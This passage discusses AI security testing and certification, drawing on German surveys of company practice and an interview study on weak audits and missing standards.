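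The public seems to want outside assessors. According to mobiFlip, 73% of the 1,009 people in a TÜV survey in Germany considered voluntary certificates and quality marks from independent bodies important, and only 6% trusted manufacturers most to test safety. TÜV sells such certificates, so it benefits from this result. The survey also measures demand for a label rather than for any particular test.

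### What companies do now

About half of the companies in Germany that use AI test it before deployment, according to *Nur jedes zehnte Unternehmen gegen KI-gestützte Angriffe gerüstet*. TÜV-Verband and the federal cybersecurity agency surveyed more than 500 companies with at least 20 employees. The table shows what the AI users among them do.

| Measure | Share of companies using AI |
|---|---|
| Quality assurance and human review of critical results | 67% |
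| Restricted access rights | 64% |
| Protection of sensitive data, for example by making it anonymous | 62% |
| Tests before deployment for security and other criteria | 52% |
| Logging or monitoring of AI use | 40% |
| None of these | 8% |

The 52% is probably an upper limit for security testing, because a company could answer yes whether it tried an assistant on a few awkward questions or hired a red team for a month. The survey figures also don't show whether any company followed a standard. More companies restrict access than test, which is encouraging because access restrictions still protect a company from an attack that its tests missed. The low figure for logging is more worrying, because a company without logs may never learn that an attack succeeded. Only 42% check their AI suppliers, which limits how much pressure contracts can put on suppliers.

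Interviews give some idea of what stops organisations from following standards. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK about trustworthy AI, a broader subject that includes security. Eleven mentioned a lack of AI-specific standards and eight a lack of tools for assessing AI. Thirteen described a rush to adopt AI without properly considering the risks. Five were confused about what the AI Act would mean for them.

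The researchers recruited participants through their own professional networks, and none was a machine learning engineer, although six worked in IT infrastructure or cybersecurity. The numbers therefore can't be generalised to industry as a whole. Some participants who complained about missing standards may not have known about ISO/IEC 5338 or ISO/IEC 42001 (on managing AI in an organisation), both published in December 2023.

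Participants' accounts of existing certificates give more reason to doubt that certification will improve security. Company bonuses often depended on obtaining a certificate, so employees had a reason to assess their systems generously. Auditors sometimes discussed their findings with the company before writing the official report. Two participants, both in IT or cybersecurity roles, described financial pressure on auditors to approve. Assessments focused more on whether documents existed than on their quality.

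Three participants no longer considered ISO standards sufficient and wanted real-time technical assessments. Two wanted certificates that someone could validate with numbers. An attack success rate would be one such number. An outsider could check it by repeating the test, but it would mean little if the company had chosen weak attacks.

Participants also expected most companies to do only the minimum the law requires. Seven thought that fines or orders to stop an activity helped at least somewhat, while five considered fines too low or not effective enough. Some suggested that prohibiting an activity would work better because it would cost a company more. The equivalent for security testing would be to let a regulator keep a system off the market until it passed a test, and the regulator would then need to define what counts as passing.
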